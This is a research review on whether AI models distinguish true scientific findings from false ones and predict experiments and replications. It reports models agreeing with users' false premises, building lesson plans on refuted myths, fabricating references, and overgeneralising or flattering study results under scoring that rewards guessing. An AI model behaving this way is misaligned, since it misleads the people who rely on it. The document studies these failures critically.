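GPT-6 Astra's error is 47% lower than the error from always predicting no effect. Part of the remaining error is chance variation in the trials, which no forecaster could predict. With that variation removed, for the effects where Vivalt could calculate it, Astra's error is 62% lower. Its median miss was 0.053 standard deviations. When Vivalt predicted the results of older evaluations of development programmes from other studies of the same intervention and outcome, the median miss was 0.093. The gap is only suggestive because the two sets of studies differ, but it fits the optimists' view that a model draws on more than the handful of papers about one intervention.

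The exaggeration was also mostly gone. When one of the three newest models forecast one effect to be 0.10 standard deviations larger than another, the reported effect was on average 0.086 to 0.090 larger. If the forecasts were double the true effects, that difference would be 0.05. The models are better than GPT-4, but the method and the kinds of treatment also changed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the models.

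Vivalt's models also gave useful information about their own uncertainty. Each was supposed to give ranges that would contain the result 80% of the time. Five of the six models' ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, while GPT-5.1's were too narrow and contained it only 65% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so a reader could tell which ones to trust less.

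Leaked results probably don't explain this performance. No model reported recalling a result from the sampled papers, although models did recall some from papers Vivalt had excluded because of earlier disclosures. After Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those a model had forecast best, the model's forecasts still beat the average of the other papers.

The selection of questions is a bigger concern. The registered plans yielded 14,103 possible questions, but only 1,459 were kept across the whole study, mostly because the finished papers contained no clearly matching number. Vivalt also favoured studies with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to forecast. Economists may also mostly test things that are likely to work a little. Vivalt raises this possibility, asking what the field gains from research whose results models can already forecast so well.

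### Popular myths

Most of the false regularities people meet are broad claims about how minds work, rather than claims about the specific treatments that experiments test. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, gave four models 50 such broad claims from a 2009 book on popular psychology, including that handwriting reveals personality and that lie detectors work. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 accepted 8% of them, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. People accepted 51% and 63% in the two human results used for comparison.

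Every statement on the list counts as false, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The answer key is also debatable in places. For example, many readers would defend the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatise people and cause harm, which the key lists as a myth.

The study of myths about the brain by Richter and colleagues included 16 true statements, which answers the objection that chatbots might simply reject every statement. The three chatbots got only 6% to 17% of their answers to these wrong while still rejecting most of the myths, so they were able to tell true statements from false ones. This ability doesn't extend to every topic. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026) gave a 30-item test of knowledge about autism to 178 people in Spain and to GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, and the people endorsed fewer misconceptions than the models did.

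Koopman and Zuccon's results depended considerably on wording. Models accepted the most myths when the prompt began with "I truly believe" and generally the fewest when it began with "I'm very sceptical of". In a harder test, the researchers had a model write a passage defending each myth, then included that passage as background when they asked the model about the myth. Acceptance rose to 65% for Llama 3.3, 51% for Gemini and 41% for GPT-4o, but Llama 4 accepted only 4%, half its rate on neutral prompts. When the passage explained why the statement was a myth, acceptance fell to 8% for GPT-4o and to zero for the other three.

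The models could evidently argue both for and against a myth. The prompt strongly affected which case shaped the answer, so a low error rate on neutral questions may not hold for questions worded differently.

Teachers rarely ask neutral questions. A teacher who believes in learning styles, the idea that some pupils learn best by seeing and others by hearing, is more likely to ask for materials for "visual learners" than to ask whether the idea is true. Leonhardt (2025), in *Myths about the brain*, reports that all three chatbots in the study by Richter and colleagues responded to this request with suggestions and did not mention that research has refuted the idea. This was the usual outcome when a request assumed a myth was true. Optimists can fairly reply that the model has the correct information and only failed to offer it, but the teacher still leaves with a lesson plan built on a myth.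 A model's tendency to agree with its user can do more damage in longer conversations.

### Experiments in the natural sciences

Models have done much worse at predicting experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 405 questions drawn from studies published after March 2025. For each question, the models were told the set-up and what was measured, and had to predict what happened. They were right 14% to 26% of the time, while specialists in the relevant fields were right about 20% of the time.

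Random guessing could account for part of these already low scores. About 40% of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options, so guessing on those alone would score roughly 10% to 13% overall. Accuracy generally fell when models had to answer in their own words, and fell further when they had to give a number.

Sehwag and colleagues found that models often failed to select the background facts that mattered, so having absorbed those facts in training, as the optimistic view assumes, was not enough. Supplying background facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, and repeating facts that a model could already state also helped. But when a model wrote its own background notes first, its accuracy usually fell.

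Specialists were clearly better than the models at judging which questions they could answer. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they judged impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they judged very feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of their feasibility or confidence ratings. A laboratory could act on the specialists' confident predictions and ignore the rest, but it could not sort the models' predictions this way.

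This conflicts with Vivalt's finding that models gave wider ranges for harder forecasts. Most of Vivalt's models are newer, and a numerical range may capture uncertainty better than a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The tasks also differ, because most effects in economics trials are small, so a forecast of a small benefit is rarely far off, whereas a chemistry experiment can produce a result unlike any other. Nobody has tested the newest models on both kinds of question using the same measure of confidence, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. SciPredict's scores should not be read as a limit on what current models can do, but they are a good reason not to assume that a record on survey experiments will hold in other sciences.

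### Predicting a result and knowing a law

Even a perfect record of predicting experiments would not be enough to show that a model can tell true laws from false ones. Each prediction concerns one treatment, one population and one time, and often counts as correct if it gets the direction right. A law covers many populations and times, including some nobody has studied, and often gives a specific number.

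False laws can make correct predictions. Suppose one model treats 3.5% participation as the point at which protests become unstoppable, while another treats success as gradually more likely as crowds grow. Both will predict that a movement with 5% participation is more likely to win than one with 1%, and both will usually be right. The same applies to other failed constants when a weaker version of the claim is still supported. A model that uses the false constant can get a perfect score on a test that only checks the direction of an effect, so the test can't show whether the model has separated the sound part of the claim from the unsound part.

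Knowing a law also means knowing when it holds, and models seem to be weaker at this. In an interaction, the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a message persuades the young but not the old. Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. According to the summary in *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A model with that record would often be right that a treatment works, but much less often right about when it works. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but Vivalt's overall error scores do not show whether they have.

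Predicting what a study will report is also different from predicting what is true, and BrainBench measures only the first. The preregistered experiments in the *Nature* study and in Vivalt's sample are better evidence because researchers had less freedom to select results, but each is still a single study whose result could be off by chance. Researchers can find out whether models spot findings that won't hold up only by asking about claims that are later retested, as they do in forecasts of replications.

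The test has to be narrower still for a claimed constant. The two models of protest agree when comparing 1% with 5% participation, but they differ over smaller intervals. One predicts a jump in the success rate between 3% and 4% and no further gain between 5% and 7%, while the other predicts hardly any change over the first interval and a small gain over the second. Forecasts for such cases would show which regularity an AI model relies on, but there are too few protest movements of that size to score the forecasts.

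## The case that models repeat or invent what sounds right

Sceptics explain a chatbot's answer about protests more simply, as the sort of sentence that usually follows such a question. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, the Berkeley computer scientist Dan Klein calls AI systems "plausibility engines" rather than "truth engines".

The argument begins with pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the developer adjusts the model until it gives high probability to an enormous body of human-written text. Nothing in this stage checks whether the text is true. A qualified truth can be worded in so many ways that a simple false rule, which tends to have only one wording, can become the most likely sentence. Suppose 100 web pages discuss how long a habit takes to form. Forty state that it takes 21 days, and the other 60 explain, each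 in its own words, that the time varies widely between people and habits. The most likely single sentence is then the false one, even though most of the pages are right.

This explains why a model repeats a false law, but not why it generates one that nobody ever wrote down. Sceptics can point to a theorem to explain the second case.

### Why true training text would not be enough

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model that predicts text well will fabricate certain facts even if its training text contains no errors. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. It applies to calibrated models, where calibration refers to how often a model writes something, not how confident it sounds. A statement that a calibrated model generates one time in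 a million should, on average, make up about a millionth of real text.

The proof runs roughly like this:

1. Real text keeps bringing up facts that the training text did not contain. Statisticians call their share the missing mass.
2. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of the missing mass. A birdwatcher who has made 100 sightings, 20 of them of species seen only once, should expect about a 20% chance that the next bird belongs to a new species.
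3. A calibrated model must give unseen statements about as much total probability as real text does, which would be 20% with the birdwatcher's numbers.
4. The model cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to falsehoods.

For n training documents, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

fabrication rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

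This version gives no useful limit for birthdays, because each person has one true date and 364 false ones, and 300 ÷ 364 is 0.82. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derived a tighter bound that replaces this term with 2 ÷ 364 and also allows for questions and "I don't know" answers. Suppose a model learns from a billion examples, and 20% of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else. If the model is calibrated, it must get at least about 19% of birthday questions wrong. A calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20%, so the true minimum can't be much higher than 19%.

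### Sorting statements and writing them

Kalai and colleagues also connect errors in writing to errors in sorting true statements from false ones. They imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, which they assume to be true, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1 ÷ (number of possible errors), and otherwise rejects it. Then:

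error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration

Both kinds of sorting mistake lead to errors in writing. If the model accepts a false statement, it must give that statement a fairly high probability, so it will sometimes write it. If it rejects a true statement, it gives too little probability to something people write. A calibrated model has to spread the missing probability over other improbable statements, most of which are false. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the sorting test.

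A model that misjudges the truth of 10% of statements about a topic should get roughly 20% or more wrong when it writes such statements itself, if the possible errors far outnumber the truths. However, this true-or-false test is easier than the sorting a reader needs. Its false statements are random errors, which are usually easier to reject than famous ones, and it counts every statement in the training text as true. If that text presented the 3.5% protest rule as a law, accepting the rule would count as correct.

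### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train a model further using feedback on its answers, which could teach it to admit that it doesn't know someone's birthday. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a model scores higher by guessing than by declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

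They propose that tests announce a confidence threshold, t, and charge t ÷ (1 − t) points for a mistake. A model that has a probability p of being right can then expect this score from answering:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Declining scores zero, and answering has a higher expected score exactly when p is greater than t. The last column shows the expected score from answering for a model that is 60% confident.

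| Answer only if confidence exceeds | Cost of a mistake | Expected score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 |

(The preprint lists a cost of 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues make an argument about incentives, but they did not train models under different scoring rules to see how much fabrication would fall. Their argument fits the results for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after further training.

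### Rare constants and famous ones

The theorem applies fairly well to rarely cited constants. For example, the effect of a recession on unemployment in one small country might appear in a single working paper. A model whose training data included that number only once is in much the same position as it is with an obscure birthday.

But constants are not completely arbitrary. The simplest version of the theorem assumes that unseen statements are equally likely to be true on average, though an economist who had never seen the working paper would still find some values far more credible than others. *Innovation* (2026) extends the theorem and describes a looser condition that lets these chances differ by a limited factor. Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason for models to make errors on facts that follow from a rule, such as sums. Social regularities seem to lie between sums and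 arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Vivalt's models forecast the results of unpublished economics trials better than the average of other papers did, so effect sizes must follow patterns to some extent. A model can therefore get an unseen constant roughly right and still invent its exact value.

The theorem doesn't cover famous false constants, such as the unfounded but widely repeated positivity ratio of 2.9013, because its proof assumes that the training text is true. Kalai and colleagues list such inherited errors under "garbage in, garbage out" but don't analyze them formally. The break-even rule doesn't help either. A model that has seen a number hundreds of times without a rebuttal may be 95% confident in it, and under the rule it should then answer.

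Models can also get true facts wrong when those facts are repeated often. By Kalai and Vempala's reasoning, there is no statistical reason for models to invent references, because a published paper's title usually appears in many places, but models have invented them anyway. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which only 7% of the references in ChatGPT's medical texts were fully accurate. In a 2026 audit of surgical information, about a third of the references from the worst models were still fabricated or impossible to verify. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many details.

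### A literature short of failures

Even a model that reproduced the research literature perfectly would inherit its bias towards positive results. Chauhan measures this bias with a "null result gap", the share of hypotheses reported as successful in the literature minus the share that are true. For psychology, Chauhan takes the first share to be 92% and uses a replication rate of 36% for the second, a gap of 56 percentage points. Using SCORE's newer rate of 49%, which covers more fields, would lower the gap to 43 points. Even that is probably too high, because many findings that fail to replicate reflect real but smaller effects.

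Chauhan argues that automated research systems can widen the gap in three steps. A search for a hypothesis tends to bring up papers that support it, since papers often describe null results in different language and may leave them out of the abstract. The model then turns mixed evidence into a tidy story. Finally, an automated reviewer may reward fluent and novel claims over well-supported ones. Chauhan assigns these steps factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 and multiplies them to get an amplification of 2.18. Nobody measured the factors in a working system, so the result is only an illustration and shouldn't be given to two decimals.

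Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a reserve that runs down with use. In 2016, a replication across many laboratories found little support for it. A system that retrieved only earlier papers would find a coherent set of positive results and could propose new research based on them.

It is less clear that models have absorbed a general optimism about research. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes testing this hypothesis by giving models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and checking whether they overrate the chances of the trials that failed. The evidence from social science is mixed. GPT-4 exaggerated the effects in survey experiments, but the newest models in Vivalt's study hardly did.

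When the question is neutral, models reject most of the most popular myths, although the simple form of the likely-text argument implies that they would accept these too. These myths have been widely rebutted, so the training text also contains the corrections. The risk is probably greater for claims that researchers cite often but rarely rebut.

Even a single abstract can mislead a model about a trial's results. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on the abstracts of 30 cancer trials. None of the treatments had shown a significant benefit on the trial's main outcomes, but every abstract made the treatment look helpful. The models rated the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10 based on each abstract and on a neutral version of it. In an earlier study, experts gave ratings 0.71 points higher after reading the flattering version, and all 22 models showed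 a larger shift.

The flattery also remained when the models rewrote the abstracts in plain language. Three models judging these summaries rated the treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from a flattering abstract. Many of the models could detect the flattery when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet told the two versions apart with 97% accuracy, although the average was only 67%. But even models that scored above 80% were swayed more than the experts. As with myths about the brain, a model could recognise an error without using that knowledge in its answers. Yun and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier and found that suitable prompts could reduce the effect.

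Relying on abstracts may lead models to overstate findings, even without deliberate flattery. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model interpreted a paper's main result as stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section. The study covered one model and one publisher, and the concern applies mainly outside the social sciences and humanities.

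### Retracted papers

A retraction, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper, is the clearest correction a model could learn from. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three downloadable models without web access about 161 retracted papers. All had attracted a lot of attention online and been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Given each paper's title and abstract, GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%.

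The models had learned something about retractions. All three identified the same 14 papers, whereas independent guesses at the same rates would be expected to agree on fewer than one. Given the full text of papers that no journal had retracted, they wrongly reported a retraction in only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers. So a reader learns almost nothing from one of these models' answers that a paper has not been retracted.

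Correct answers often came with wrong explanations. For example, Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to concerns that included fabricated data. The journal's notice instead cited the unclear origin of the materials, how the experiments were carried out and doubts about the electrical measurements.

The models also could not make up for missing knowledge by examining the papers. Thelwall asked them whether articles from eight journals contained clear errors in their methods. Depending on the model and journal, they answered yes for 58% to almost 100% of the articles. Some of the errors they named did not exist, and others were as minor as a missing decimal point. When a model reports errors in nearly every article, its answers do little to distinguish good articles from bad ones.

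Knowing more about retractions would help models catch only some of the errors they inherit. Journals seldom retract a paper just because its finding failed to replicate, so many discredited regularities come from papers that were never retracted.

### Summaries that claim too much

A model can also turn a sound finding into a false law when summarising it. In one part of their study, Peters and Chin-Yee had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise 100 medical articles that experts had already summarised for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries were significantly more likely than the articles to contain a broad conclusion, while the experts' summaries were not.

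The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. This result is usually described as "nearly five times as likely", which exaggerates the difference when broad conclusions are common. If 40% of the experts' summaries contained one, for example, 76% of the models' would, which is less than twice the share.

One of the abstracts reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, at two specific doses "was superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control" over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". It left out the doses and the 26 weeks, and turned a result about blood sugar into a general claim about safety.

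Later models mostly did worse. The table shows how many more broad conclusions 100 summaries of medical abstracts contained than the abstracts themselves, when the models received a plain request.

| Developer | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 14; GPT-4 Turbo: 30 | ChatGPT-4o: 45; ChatGPT-4.5: 21 |
| Meta | Llama 2: 31 | Llama 3.3: 69 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2: −1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 11; Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 20 |

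For the Claude models, the difference from the original abstracts was not statistically significant. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. At a temperature of zero, which makes a model's choice of words least random, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at the more usual 0.7.

All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and evidence on newer ones is indirect. In *Generics in science communication*, people and models were asked to choose the best wording for a finding with a medium-sized effect. ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, compared with 6% of people. DeepSeek-V3.1 usually preferred "This study suggests", as people did. These preferences concern a single sentence, so they don't show whether either model now writes more careful summaries.

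In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. A doctor may reasonably want to know whether a treatment works, not just whether it worked in one trial. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some broad conclusions are justified, but they did not check which of the models' broad conclusions were justified. Their results therefore show that models remove limits from findings, but not how often this makes a claim false.

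### Abstaining, searching and weighing evidence

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the idea that fabrication is inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The theorem is consistent with this, since it applies to calibrated models, and training after pretraining can deliberately make a model less calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that has a database of answers and a calculator, and can reply "I don't know", need never fabricate anything, though it would leave many questions unanswered.

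Web search can help with rare constants and retractions because the model no longer has to rely on memory. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reports that OpenScholar, a model built for literature reviews, outperformed PhD students and postdocs in a *Nature* study. But search cannot find failures that nobody published, and if it finds nothing useful, the usual scoring still rewards a guess.

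Some sceptics also draw broader conclusions than their evidence supports. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in studies evaluating AI generalise from particular models to AI as a whole. Thelwall similarly generalises from three offline models, concluding in the abstract that language models have little ability to recognise retracted studies, although with an exception for models that check online.

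Other models have judged research more sensibly. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested several on papers about microbes and cancer. All of them rated the strength of the evidence much as experts did, with GPT-5 slightly stricter and two Gemini models slightly more lenient. They were less reliable at finding specific mistakes. A human evaluator found four errors in how the papers presented their results. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught one of them, and the other models caught none, but GPT-5 found three errors that the evaluator had missed. Agreeing with experts also doesn't guarantee that a model is right, because experts took ego depletion seriously for years before the large replication failed.

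## Can AI predict which findings will replicate?

Replication forecasts are a firmer test than agreement with experts, because they can be checked against new data. On the optimistic view, models have learned the clues that separate sound findings from weak ones, so they should give higher probabilities to claims that later replicate. On the sceptical view, models only produce what sounds right, so they should do about as well as a person who judges findings by how plausible they seem.

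In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology predicted whether 27 high-profile findings had replicated. They were right 59% of the time, which is better than guessing, and 67% of the time when they were also told how strong the original evidence was. A model that is right 60% of the time may therefore be judging only plausibility.

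Vu and Faridani built a forecast that doesn't require reading the paper. It calculates the chance of a successful replication from the test statistic behind the study's p-value, how large true effects tend to be in that field, and how the replicators chose their sample size. Across 70 studies from three older replication projects, its Brier score was 0.216. Prediction markets, in which academics traded contracts on the same replications and the final price served as the forecast, did almost as well, at 0.220. The formula did better in economics (0.188 against 0.226), while the markets did better in social science (0.190 against 0.217). An AI system that reads whole papers and scores 0.22 may have learned little more than that studies with small p-values replicate more often.

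### People and machines in SCORE

Adam Russell, the DARPA manager who proposed SCORE, wanted a kind of credit score for science, according to The New York Times (2026). Two teams collected human forecasts for about 3,000 papers. The repliCATS project, led from the University of Melbourne, had groups discuss each claim and combined their estimates mathematically. Replication Markets used prediction markets and surveys that offered rewards for accuracy.

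*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) checked both sets of forecasts against 37 large replications. By the most favourable metric, repliCATS was right 78% of the time and Replication Markets 76%. That is a difference of one study, and either figure could be off by about 14 percentage points through chance alone. The median results were 68% for repliCATS and 73% for Replication Markets.

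Both teams had an AUC of 0.76. AUC measures discrimination as the chance that a forecaster gives a higher score to a randomly chosen claim that replicated than to a randomly chosen one that failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not measure calibration, so a forecaster whose probabilities are all far too high can still score 1.

Three other teams built automated systems. MACROSCORE, from the University of Southern California, centred on a knowledge graph, a database that links scientific claims to one another, and MACRO-SCORE's *Scoring Scientific Research* describes plans to add networks of citations and co-authors. TwoSix Technologies developed a system called A+. Synthetic Markets, from Pennsylvania State University, replaced the human traders in a prediction market with software bots. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for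 Estimating Scientific Replicability*, describe a closely related market from the same university:

1. Software extracts 41 features from a paper, such as its statistical evidence, its authors' records, its journal and its funding.
2. Each bot stands for one earlier paper whose replication result is known. It buys only "will replicate" contracts or only "will not replicate" contracts, depending on that result.
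3. A bot buys if the new paper's features are close enough to those of its own paper and the price is right.
4. Every purchase moves the price, and the closing price is the forecast.

During training, bots that make money stay in the market and produce slightly altered copies of themselves.

Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that scores from the three SCORE systems modestly resembled the spread of human judgements, but none of the systems could separate claims that replicated from claims that did not. One likely reason is that the teams had few replication results to learn from and designed the systems to predict the experts' assessments instead. Even a system that predicted those assessments perfectly would only have matched the experts' AUC of 0.76, and errors in prediction would have lowered it.

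The failure dampened earlier hopes. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) had trained statistical models on four large replication projects in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, and the Center for Open Science now advises some caution about such successes. But SCORE began in 2019 and its systems predate current language models, so their results are weak evidence about what a model trained on much of the research literature can do.

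### Three rounds of a public contest

The Center for Open Science began its own contest, the *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), which was open to any automated method. For each claim, teams received details of the article, the result chosen for replication and, where available, its effect size and p-value. They also got hundreds of past replication results for training. For each new claim, they submitted a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to replicate.

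| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Source of the replications | SCORE | SCORE | Health behaviour project |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap between top and bottom fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

The last row compares replication rates for the fifth of claims that the teams' best models rated highest and the fifth they rated lowest. In round 2, about 78% of the top fifth and 33% of the bottom fifth replicated. In round 3, the figures were 61% and 29%.

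Teams in Round 1 almost completely failed to predict which findings would replicate, even though they had the p-values. Every team beat random numbers, which score 0.33 on average, but every team would have done better by answering 50% each time. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports a median AUC of 0.53. Vu and Faridani's formula might have struggled here too, since they tested it on experiments from older projects, while SCORE's claims come from many more fields and often from surveys or government statistics.

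In round 2, every team's best model beat 0.25. The median AUC rose to 0.66, and the median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. The top models matched or surpassed earlier efforts to predict whether the same claims would replicate, depending on the comparison.

The reason for the gain is less clear. Seven of the 15 teams were new, so stronger entrants may account for some of it. The organisers had also released the round 1 results for training, which gave teams 132 examples from the same programme as the new claims. Learning the overall replication rate would improve calibration but could not raise the AUC, so the models must have learned something about which claims hold up, though it could be specific to SCORE's sample.

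Round 3 partly tested this, because its claims came from a separate project on health behaviour. Teams submitted forecasts for 46 claims, 41 of which had a completed replication. The models still ranked claims fairly well, but seven teams did worse than they would have by forecasting 50% for every claim.

### Why the scores got worse in round 3

The Center for Open Science attributes much of the decline to poor calibration. When models rated claims as very likely to replicate, those claims replicated much less often than the ratings implied. Teams had seen replication rates of 52% and 55% in the earlier rounds and may have expected a similar rate, but only 46% of the new claims replicated.

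An error of that size sounds too small to matter. If every forecast is 10 points too high, the Brier score rises by only 0.01. However, the models had very little to lose. A Brier score has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty depends only on the share of claims that replicate, and it was about 0.25 in all three rounds. Resolution lowers the score when forecasts separate claims with different chances of replicating. Suppose a forecaster sorted the round 3 claims into the bottom fifth, the top fifth and the rest, and gave each group exactly the right probability. With replication rates of 29% in the bottom fifth and 61% in the top fifth, resolution would be only 0.01 and the score about 0.24. If the forecasts were 10 points too high, nearly all of that advantage would disappear.

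The same calculation for round 2 gives about 0.227, even with perfect calibration. A model that made finer distinctions could do better, and the best individual models may have separated claims more sharply than the average. To get below the center's target of 0.20, a typical entry would have to rank claims better, because better calibration alone would not be enough.

Forty-one claims, about eight in each fifth, are also too few to explain the decline with much confidence. A true replication rate of 55% could easily produce 46% in a sample this small, so health research may be no less replicable than the fields in SCORE. Chance could also explain part of the models' success or failure.

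The contest's rules allowed language models, agents built on them and older machine-learning methods, but the organisers' published results do not list which teams used which. The 0.66 might therefore have come from language models that judged each claim from wide reading, or from statistical programs that weighed p-values and sample sizes. The center promised a fuller analysis for the autumn of 2026, but it had apparently not appeared by early December.

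Brian Nosek, the center's director, told The New York Times after round 2 that AI was picking up some kind of signal but "would have to get a lot more accurate to use on its own". The round 3 results are consistent with his assessment.

### Markets that mix people and bots

Combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts improved predictions of survey experiments, so combining human and AI forecasts might also help predict replications. Chakravorti and colleagues tested this in April 2023. They trained bots on 402 replication results and recruited 97 researchers from six fields. In each field, people and bots traded together for 12 hours in a market on five claims from SCORE whose replication results were still unpublished. The researchers also ran markets with only bots and, in three fields, with only people.

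The bots-only market predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, at closing prices between 0.61 and 0.76. Seventeen did, so it was right 17 times, compared with 16 for the mixed market. The published prices give Brier scores of 0.249 for the bots-only market and 0.246 for the mixed market. A forecast of 57% for every claim, the share that replicated, would also have scored 0.246.

On the 15 claims traded in all three kinds of market, the people-only markets scored 0.244, the mixed markets 0.258 and the bot-only markets 0.262. Adding bots could make a forecast better or worse. A psychology claim that failed to replicate closed at 0.17 in the people-only market and 0.57 in the mixed one, while a sociology claim that did replicate closed at 0.23 and 0.77 respectively.

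Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that mixed markets consistently matched or beat both people alone and bots alone. In a public review titled *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, the pseudonymous Chocolate Lobster, with Huang and colleagues (2026), objects that the results contradict this. In psychology, for example, people alone had an average error of 0.378, compared with 0.523 for the mixed markets. The reviewers add, correctly, that five claims per field are too few to support a ranking, and that beating bots that never predict failure shows little. The bots made their largest average error in psychology, the field that supplied 252 of their 402 training examples, so a shortage of similar examples does not explain their performance.

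These bots are not language models, and the experiment predates current ones. It shows that adding people to a poor forecaster does not reliably produce a good one, but it does not show whether experts and a strong language model would do better together.

### Fourteen simulated replications

In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and three small open models play the participants in 14 studies instead of asking the models for forecasts. The studies came from Many Labs 2, a large replication project. Nine of the findings had replicated with people and five had not. Each model answered every study's questions 1,000 times. The researchers counted a significant effect in the original direction as a prediction that the finding would replicate.

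The headline result was an F1 score of 0.77 for Mistral 7B. F1 combines two shares: the share of findings supported by the model that had replicated, and the share of replicated findings that the model supported. Predicting success for all 14 studies would have scored slightly higher, at 0.78.

F1 does not directly count correct predictions that a finding will fail to replicate, so it may understate the model's performance. The published figures imply that Mistral correctly predicted the results of 8 of the 11 studies for which it gave usable answers. Always predicting success would have been correct for 7.

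The results also depended on how random the models' answers were. Raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 cut its F1 from 0.67 to 0.36. At low temperatures, the simulated participants were often nearly identical, which inflated some effect sizes to as much as 21.6, while no effect in the human studies exceeded 2. When all the simulated participants gave the same answer, no effect size could be calculated, and the researchers counted that as a prediction that the finding would not replicate. A model could therefore get credit for spotting a weak finding just because its answers didn't vary.

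### Contamination and undisclosed results

Many Labs 2 published its results in 2018, years before the four models were trained. Some of the findings it tested are famous, including one by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about whether people will travel 20 minutes to save money on a purchase. A model's training data may have included reports of which findings replicated, and this could affect its simulated answers even though nobody asked it about replication.

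Contamination is especially hard to avoid in this field because a replication result leaks through the replication report, news stories, and later papers that describe the original finding more cautiously. Hiding the title and authors does not help if the model recognises the experiment from its description. A model with web access can look up the answer.

Prior knowledge contaminates the test only when the model has already learned the result of the replication it is supposed to predict. A good forecaster should know that similar treatments have usually failed, and may use that to judge a new claim. Knowing the replication result makes an answer useful to someone who asks about ego depletion, but it doesn't show how the model would judge a finding that nobody has retested, and most findings have not been retested.

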